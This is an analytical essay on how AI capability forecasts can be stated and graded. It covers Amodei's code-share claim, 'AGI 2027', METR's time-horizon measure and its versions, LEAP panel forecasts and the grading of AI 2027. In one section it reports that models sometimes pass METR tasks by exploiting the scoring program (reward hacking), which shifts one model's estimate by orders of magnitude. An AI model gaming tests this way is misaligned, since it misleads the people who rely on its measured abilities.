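In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, forecast that AI would soon be writing 90% of code. AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades well-known predictions, lists this forecast under 2025 in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) and marks it "Missed". But Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, as saying in January 2026 that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Todd thinks AI company leaders have generally been only a little too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months usually took between six and 18, which would make this forecast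 late rather than wrong.

The graders can disagree because Amodei's 90% forecast doesn't specify whose code to count or how to count it. It could mean code written at Anthropic, at software companies or by every programmer in the world. If a model produces 1,000 lines and programmers delete 400, rewrite 100 and add 100 of their own, the model's share depends on whether the deleted and rewritten lines count.

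| Way of counting | AI's share | Verdict on "90%" |
|---|---|---|
| Lines produced | 1,000 of 1,100, or 91% | Hit |
| Lines in the finished program that no person wrote or changed | 500 of 700, or 71% | Miss |

This probably matters for Anthropic's own numbers too. In June 2026, five months after Cherny's "pretty much 100%", The Next Web reported that Anthropic said Claude wrote 80% of the company's code. Anthropic's staff are unlikely to have gone back to writing more of the code themselves in those five months, so the two figures most likely measure different things.

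A grader who supplies the missing criteria may also test a different claim from the one the forecaster made. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed because the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3%, from 30,723 to 36,024. That growth is good evidence against Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't show whether software had become better at reading scans, which was the prediction behind the advice. The site reports that two language models checked the verdict and agreed with it, but checking a verdict against the same criterion can't show whether that criterion fits the prediction.

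Of the five predictions the site has settled, four were wrong, and all four overestimated AI. Todd, by contrast, found that nearly everyone had underestimated it. The findings differ mainly because they draw on different forecasters. The site aims to log the "loudest" public predictions, and cautious forecasts seldom become famous. Todd's evidence comes largely from panels, where everyone answers the same questions whether or not their answers are exciting.

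### "AGI 2027"

Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, has published the *State of AI Report* every year since 2018. Each edition ends with predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. The team's rule is that every prediction should have a named event, a threshold and a deadline (State of AI Report, 2026). The last of the nine predictions in *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027," which gives a deadline but no threshold.

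The forecast specifies no event, since the team doesn't define AGI, and no threshold. Its deadline is also unclear. The next edition is due in autumn 2027, months before the year ends.

The team's earlier predictions are mostly much better. One was that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases by AI agents, and that advertising spending connected with AI agents would reach $5 billion. The team found no evidence of either and graded the prediction a miss. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, an analysis on a Korean website, Lee (2026) considers this the most useful of the previous year's predictions because readers learned that such shopping had begun but was still small.

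The team has graded 69 predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%. This rate doesn't show how well calibrated the team is, because the predictions don't include probabilities. The team would be well calibrated if it had privately given each prediction a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if it had given each one 90%. A higher hit rate isn't necessarily better either, because, as the team points out, somebody can score well without saying anything informative by predicting that nothing unusual will happen.

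Grading its own predictions also seems to have made the team generous at times. In 2021, it predicted that a small model would match the best score on ImageNet, an image recognition test, then 90.88%, with ten times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The team counted this as a hit because a Google model scored 89.53% with about five times fewer. It graded another prediction, about an official investigation of a media company, as a partial hit, explaining "Not yet, but there's still time." The team says it never edits a prediction's wording after publication, but according to a note beside one hit, the 2024 edition broadened a prediction about a chip company to "acquires or builds". We know about these cases only because the team publishes its reasons, which few forecasters do. Counting the first two as misses would lower the hit rate from 48% to 46%.

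Greater openness would not make it possible to grade "AGI 2027", because the prediction leaves AGI undefined. Lee sorted the nine predictions by how easily someone could judge them from public records a year later, and rated four easy, two moderate, two hard and this one impossible. He also presents a defence of the prediction. It may be more of a rhetorical flourish for the report's tenth year than a measurement. On this view, it is also more honest to leave the term undefined, because the choice of definition largely determines the answer: a loose one lets people say that AGI is already here, and a strict one puts it decades off.

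The second argument supports publishing several definitions, each with its own probability, rather than publishing none, which leaves readers to supply their own. For example, *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」*, an article on the Hong Kong news site etnet, says the report predicts in a highly confident tone that an AI surpassing the broad level of human intelligence will be born in 2027. The prediction contains neither that definition nor that confidence.

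The opposite forecast is no easier to grade. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus wrote, "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)." By his own count, 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 came true. Marcus co-wrote Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, so he and Benaich could use it as a test. They could each state the probability that some system will score at least 95% on it by 31 December 2027, and name two outside evaluators to do the scoring.

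### Do long-range numbers deserve any weight?

A forecast for 2050 can't be checked today, however good its criteria are. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them decades old. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. The clustering around 20 years suggests that people choose dates soon enough to be interesting but too distant for them to be embarrassed if they are wrong.

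The AI Impacts surveys don't show that pattern. The forecast wait until a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the 2024 one. Researchers were probably responding to progress in AI, but forecasts that respond to new evidence can still be wrong by decades.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the best-known case against using such numbers in policy. They were writing about the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that there are no similar past events to base an estimate on, and no well-tested theory of how extinction would come about. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and forecasters can't build up a track record on events so rare. The 2022 tournament supports this last point, since good short-term forecasters did not lean towards any particular view of the long-term risks.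 The argument is weaker for dates of AI capabilities, because progress towards them can at least be measured and roughly extrapolated.

Grace defends her survey in the AI Impacts FAQ by arguing that governments act on guesses about the future anyway, which also answers this objection. Her argument doesn't justify the precision of the published figures, and she would use a reliable quantitative model instead wherever one existed.

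How much the imprecision matters depends on the decision. Suppose a ministry could spend £1 million on a retraining plan that would save £50 million if AI took over most office work by 2035. The plan pays for itself if the probability is above 1/50, or 2%. An official can therefore make the decision without knowing whether the chance is 20% or 60%, because both are far above the threshold. The imprecision is a problem only when credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, such as 0.12% and 20%. The official then has to judge which side is right, and no forecaster's track record can support that judgement.

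*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, recommends that planners use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as point estimates to optimise around. Defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and governments could prepare for the early arrival of AGI in the same way. The report also recommends asking more conditional questions. A minister can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular policy would change the probability, so forecasters should be asked for estimates with and without the policy.

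This is sensible advice, though it doesn't get rid of the probabilities. A government can't prepare for every scenario, and choosing which ones are plausible is a less open way of judging how likely they are. The suggestion that planners decide in advance which events would make them think again may be more useful. The proposed triggers include AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own and the automation of more than half of AI research. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) repeats Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26% of the company's research, so planners might have to decide quite soon whether the second trigger has been met. They would need to know whose research counts, what unit it is measured in and who measures it. Amodei left the equivalent details out of his forecast about code.

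## Forecasts of a capability trend: what must be stated before they can be tested

A trajectory estimate is a forecast of how a measure of AI capability will change over time, such as "the length of task that AI can complete will double every four months". To make the forecast testable, the forecaster has to say exactly how to measure the capability. Choices that seem technical can change the result by more than the forecasters' estimates differ from each other.

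The best-documented case is the time horizon, a measure published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the leading models' horizon at 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

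### How METR estimates a time horizon

To measure how long tasks take, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each one as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. These people have about five years' experience on average but have never seen the project. A two-hour task in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is therefore comparable to two hours' work by a new hire, not by someone who already knows the code.

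Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid measurement of how long people take on 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Estimates are much more common among the longest tasks. According to METR (2026), people had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

The model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which relates the chance of success p to the human time t in minutes:

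ln[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, or log-odds. A more capable model has a higher α, and the log-odds fall by β each time the task length doubles. At 50% success the log-odds are zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At 80% success they are ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's time horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the whole curve. They imply a β of about 0.41, which means each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third.

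| Human time for the task | Chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The first row shows why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve and on whether a few very short tasks were faulty.

A model's success rate on an individual task can be far from 50% even when the task is as long as the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

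### The success threshold

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out about three and a half months apart, in August and November 2025. How much AI progressed between the two releases depends on which success rate one looks at.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Increase | 111% | 8% |

A forecast of a doubling by the end of November would have been right at the 50% success threshold and badly wrong at the 80% threshold. Over several years the choice of threshold matters less, because METR finds very similar growth rates at both, but it still makes a large difference to the level. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a poor guide to whether anyone can rely on a system. That is a good reason to ask for the 80% figure when the question is about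 replacing workers.

### The years of data and the version of the test

METR's January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, gives three doubling times for the 50% horizon, depending on where the trend line starts.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

All three are correct descriptions of the data. A forecaster who says only that "the METR trend will continue" could mean any of them, and after a year the fastest gives a value nearly five times that of the slowest.

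The shorter windows are more relevant if something about AI development changed in 2024, but they contain fewer models and so more noise. They may also cover a part of the horizon scale that was unusually easy to cross. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between log task length and difficulty with a flexible curve, and found that two-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. The new curve also predicted held-out results better on a set of proper scoring rules. It implies that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed most of the range from 3 to 30 minutes during 2024, when GPT-4o had a horizon of about six minutes and o1 one of about 40, which could make the trend since 2024 look faster than the underlying improvement.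 Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the published horizons grew exponentially.

A forecast must also state which version of the test it refers to. For the January update, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, removed some faulty tasks and changed the software that runs the tests. It then measured some of the same models again.

| | Old suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
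| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | −21% |

Someone might have forecast in July 2025 that no model released by the end of August would have a time horizon of at least three hours. That forecast would have been right when METR first measured GPT-5's horizon, at 138 minutes, and wrong in January 2026, when METR switched to a new task suite, although GPT-5 itself had not changed. Forecasting a ratio between models instead of a number of hours would not have solved the problem, because GPT-5's horizon was 26 times that of the first GPT-4 on the old suite and 61 times on the new one.

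In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at the 131-day rate. This is small compared with the other effects here, but it could easily change whether a close forecast turns out right. A forecaster should therefore name the version of the test and say whether later corrections to that version count.

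### Cheating and the ceiling

Models sometimes pass a test by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches the runs for signs of this, and human reviewers decide which ones to re-score. This probably has a modest effect on the estimates for most models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimates in June 2026 were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as failures gives the lowest possible figure, and counting them as successes gives the highest.

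The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, that is a year and a half of AI progress. A forecast about this model would be untestable if it didn't mention cheating, even if it defined everything else well.

Long time horizons are also hard to measure because only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. Locating a 50% horizon requires both tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. If the model completes most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the range of the data. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Timothy B. Lee points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that this uncertainty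 makes it impossible to tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

With so few long tasks, each one strongly affects the result. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes the original suite for having only 14 tasks in the range that determined the leading models' horizons. One or two more successes would noticeably raise a model's horizon, and a company could get them by training on similar problems, even without trying to improve its results on METR's chart.

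In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who joined METR that year, made an unusually well-specified forecast. She predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours on METR's software tasks by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. Seven weeks later, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra (2026) raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and doubted that METR could build tasks hard enough to measure a horizon that long. She had specified the measure, the threshold, the date and an interval, but not how to score the forecast if METR could not measure the horizon. If METR reports only "at least 16 hours" for December's best model, that will be consistent with both her original median and her revised one.

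Cotra also questions whether time horizons work for very long tasks. An hour spent debugging one failing test is hard to divide between people, but a month of software work usually consists of smaller pieces that a team can do in parallel. An AI system that reliably does 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to complete much larger projects by splitting them up. Under METR's own rule, a set of a thousand one-hour problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task, so if most long projects are collections of shorter ones, there are few tasks at the upper end of the scale.

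A poll of METR's staff dealt with the measurement ceiling by asking for forecasts conditional on METR reporting a comparable number. This avoids arguments about how to score an unmeasurable result. But if the most likely reason for not reporting a number is that models have become too capable to measure, respondents have to leave out the futures with the fastest progress, and their forecasts will be lower than what they actually expect.

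Another option is to name a substitute measure in advance. The 80% horizon is an obvious choice because it is much shorter. The best 80% value on the old suite is about three hours, so it could double twice and still be under 16 hours, which would take eight months at four months per doubling. For going further, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch AI's estimate that the index rises 14 points a year would then imply a doubling every 4.3 months. But this conversion is based on models whose horizons METR could measure, and it may not hold for models whose horizons METR can't measure.

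METR has also tried measuring capability in money. Its "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. In its first use, on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The contest has no maximum score, so models can't saturate it in the same way. But it is only one task, and METR's estimate of the human cost, about $2,500 per 1% gain in speed, is very uncertain.

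### Which tasks, and whose models?

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin considers them too artificial to support conclusions about jobs. METR itself lists many of the same differences from real work, such as that there are no other people to deal with and mistakes have minor consequences. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of task, including self-driving and using a computer. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons varied widely.

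In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on its own research work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, says that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The share rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore succeed about half the time at tasks of roughly two or three hours, which is much shorter than one would expect from METR's horizons for leading models. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

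Naam uses these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that METR's chart is misleading. He estimates that AI can complete real research tasks with 80% success when they take up to 16 minutes at OpenAI (after adjusting for badly specified tasks) and nine minutes at Google. This is strong evidence against reading METR's horizon as the length of an ordinary work assignment, but weaker evidence about the rate of progress. OpenAI warns that staff may give agents different tasks as the models improve, and if those tasks are harder, the success rate will understate the improvement. METR's fixed suite avoids that problem but is less realistic, so a forecaster has to choose between a fixed set of tasks and a realistic one.

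A forecast must also specify whether unreleased models count. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, the company's scores on its internal capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate includes unreleased models. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an earlier estimate without the newest internal models was about 1.7. The two estimates are well within each other's margin of error. Counting unreleased models could have a larger effect on the dates when milestones are reached, because a company may use a model for months before outsiders can test it.

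### Testing a doubling time

In LEAP's eighth wave, which opened on 20 April 2026, panellists forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The survey gave 1.5 hours as the best value so far. The time from 20 April to 31 December is 8.4 months, so the two most quoted doubling times give:

Every seven months: 1.5 × 2^(8.4 / 7) = 3.4 hours

Every four months: 1.5 × 2^(8.4 / 4) = 6.4 hours

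The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. As a group, the panel predicted the older, slower trend. Benjamin Todd forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. In less than three weeks the record had risen most of the way to the panel's forecast for December. Whether this refutes the seven-month trend depends on how the two models are dated. METR had already tested the model with the 1.5-hour horizon by 20 April, so its developer must have released it earlier, and the trend should start from that release. Mythos Preview also existed before METR added it to the chart, and Todd dates the three-hour mark to April. The next table shows how much the starting point changes the forecast for 31 December.

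| Starting point | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours on 20 April | 3.4 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 1.5 hours in mid-February | 4.2 hours | 9.2 hours |
| 3.1 hours on 20 April | 7.1 hours | 13.2 hours |

The slow trend starting from the Mythos Preview figure ends higher than the fast trend starting from the survey's baseline. But the Mythos Preview figure shouldn't automatically be the baseline, because a record is often partly luck, and a forecast that starts from one carries that luck forward. A fairer baseline is the value, on the forecast date, of a trend line fitted through several recent models.

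Measurement error also makes the test harder. On Time Horizon 1.1, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 2.3 times the estimate, while the forecasts of 3.4 and 6.4 hours differ by a factor of only 1.9. So even a measurement of one model taken exactly at year-end might not show which forecast was closer. A better test would be to fit a new line through all the models released after the forecast and compare its slope with the predicted one.

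Reading values off a chart adds avoidable error. Naam gives Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon as 4 hours, while the Forecasting Research Institute gives 3 hours 6 minutes. The model exceeds a forecast of 3.5 hours only if Naam's figure is used.

Mythos Preview is the last model on METR's original chart, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that require judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The update is a clear improvement as a measure of what AI can do, but horizons from the new task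 suite can't be compared directly with LEAP's 1.5-hour baseline.

The panel also forecast when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Reaching eight hours from there takes 1.2 doublings, so the experts' two medians imply a doubling time of two and a half to three and a quarter years, which is slower than any version of METR's data has shown. The two medians may have come from different people, and some may have expected progress to stall. Panellists may also have chosen a date for the second question without checking it against their answer to the first. An organiser could find out by showing each panellist the doubling time that her two answers imply and letting her revise them.

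### Extrapolating a score that stops at 100%

Task lengths have no upper limit, so a forecaster can keep doubling them. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, but a forecast that adds a fixed number of points each year, or multiplies the score by a fixed factor, will eventually pass that limit. Extrapolating the score's log-odds keeps the forecast below 100%, because log-odds grow without limit as the score approaches 100%.

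If the best score on a hypothetical benchmark rose from 10% to 30% in a year, its log-odds rose by 1.35, from −2.20 to −0.85. The forecaster adds another 1.35 for each further year and converts the result back into a percentage.

| Year | Adding 20 points | Multiplying by three | Adding 1.35 to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 62% |
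| 3 | 70% | 270% | 86% |
| 4 | 90% | – | 96% |
| 5 | 110% | – | 99% |

At low scores this is close to the repeated doubling that Todd had not expected. In log-odds, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 18.5%. The scale can also change which of two improvements looks bigger. OpenAI's success rate rose by 23 percentage points on two-to-four-hour tasks and by 22 on four-to-eight-hour tasks. In log-odds, it rose more on the longer tasks, by 1.28 compared with 1.05.

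METR's curve has the same form, so the method isn't arbitrary. If a model's ability α rises steadily, so do its log-odds of success on tasks of any fixed length, and its time horizon doubles at regular intervals. Real benchmarks follow this pattern only roughly. They mix easy and hard questions, so a score may rise quickly while models learn the easy ones and then slow down.

Faulty benchmark questions can make even a good extrapolation wrong. If the answer key is wrong for five of a benchmark's 100 questions, a model that answers every question correctly will score only 95%, and a forecast of 97% will fail however capable models become. The forecaster should therefore extrapolate ln[p / (0.95 − p)], where p is the score as a fraction, instead of ln[p / (1 − p)], so that the curve levels off at the real maximum. If the organisers later remove the five questions, a model that answered 90 correctly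 will rise from 90% to 94.7% without having improved, and a forecast of "94% by December" could come true for that reason alone.

The forecaster can prevent this by naming the version of the benchmark, but an organiser who has found mistakes may refuse to run new models on the old version. It is safer to also specify a way to convert the forecast. For example, the judge could rescore the models from the time of the forecast on the corrected questions, then shift the forecast by the change in their scores, measured in log-odds.

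### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario rather than a list of probabilities. The AI Futures Project later raised its estimate of the real pace from 65% of the scenario's pace to 75%, and then to a range of 70% to 90%.

A pace of 65% means that ten months of real progress covered six and a half months of progress in the scenario. If the pace stayed the same, an event that the scenario places in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen 24 / 0.65 ≈ 37 months after publication, in May 2028. At 90%, it would happen in June or July 2027. The percentage measures the speed of progress relative to the scenario, not the share of predictions that came true.

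The measured pace of progress against a forecast depends on the scale used. In August 2025, readers of a LessWrong thread, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), compared GPT-5 with the *AI 2027* scenario. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, had been about 64% when the scenario was published and was now 75%. The scenario predicted 85% by the end of the month. The score had therefore risen 11 of the predicted 21 percentage points, or 52% of the predicted pace. In log-odds, the same scores give 45%.

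Another reader noted that the scenario's curve put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 was at 25 minutes at the time, and he thought an eightfold rise in the rest of the year very unlikely. He was right about the deadline, since Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes, but Mythos Preview was at 3 hours 6 minutes by the following spring. In calendar time, AI progressed at roughly 70% of the scenario's pace, taking about a year to get most of the way to a level that the scenario reached in nine months. Someone who graded the scenario in December would therefore have reached a very different conclusion from someone who used the same measure in May.

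Unlike the benchmark results, revenue was ahead of the forecast. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but according to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that point. Any estimate of the overall pace has to combine revenue with the benchmarks, so it depends on how much weight each is given.

Outside assessments of *AI 2027* differ more than the group's own. thezvi thinks METR's findings at Anthropic put the acceleration of AI research several months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times too long for real research work. His comparison is informative about real work, but it isn't a fair test of the scenario, because the scenario's curve was on METR's scale and, as he acknowledges, its creators had warned that real tasks might give very different results.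 Todd adds that the scenario described the single most likely course of events, and that its creators' median dates were later. They should therefore have expected progress at somewhat less than 100% of the scenario's pace.

The group deserves credit for grading itself publicly, with numbers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that independent institutions check influential forecasting models, and the group's model would be a good candidate. An outside grader would need a complete list of the scenario's numerical claims, with the unit, data source and weight for each, and a rule for scoring measures that are ahead of schedule. Ideally the group would have published all of this with the scenario, because a grader who chose the weights now would already know which ones made the scenario look good.

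### A trajectory estimate that can be tested

The table below takes the forecast that the 80% time horizon will double every four months and fills in its missing details, as someone could have done on 20 April 2026.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure and version | METR's time horizon on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1, including any corrections METR makes to that version; runs with confirmed cheating count as failures |
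| Success threshold | 80% |
| Models that count | Any model that METR lists publicly and that its developer announced by 31 December 2026, if METR publishes the result by 31 March 2027 |
| Baseline | 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 |
| Functional form | Exponential growth, doubling every four months |
| Forecast and interval | 6.4 hours on 31 December 2026, with an 80% chance of a result between 3 and 14 hours |
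| If the measure saturates | A published lower bound counts as the result |
| If METR changes the suite | The judge takes the most capable model tested on both suites and rescales the new result by the ratio of its two horizons |
| Judge | A named researcher outside METR, the AI companies and the forecaster's organisation |
| Rival forecast to beat | Doubling every seven months from the same baseline, or 3.4 hours |

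The interval is wide because it has to cover uncertainty about the growth rate and error in the measurement. From the same baseline, METR's three doubling times alone give forecasts ranging from 3.7 to 11 hours.

The judge should measure errors in doublings, so that if the result is 6 hours, forecasts of 3 and 12 hours are equally wrong. On that scale, the midpoint between the seven-month forecast (3.4 hours) and the four-month forecast (6.4 hours) is √(3.4 × 6.4) = 4.7 hours. Any result above 4.7 hours is closer to the four-month forecast. Given only a lower bound of "at least 16 hours", the judge could still tell which forecast was closer, but not how far off either was.

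METR's update of 20 November means that this forecast would probably have needed the row about changing the suite. The rescaling is crude, since the January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by only 11%. Its advantage is that both forecasters would have agreed to it in April, before either knew whom it would help.
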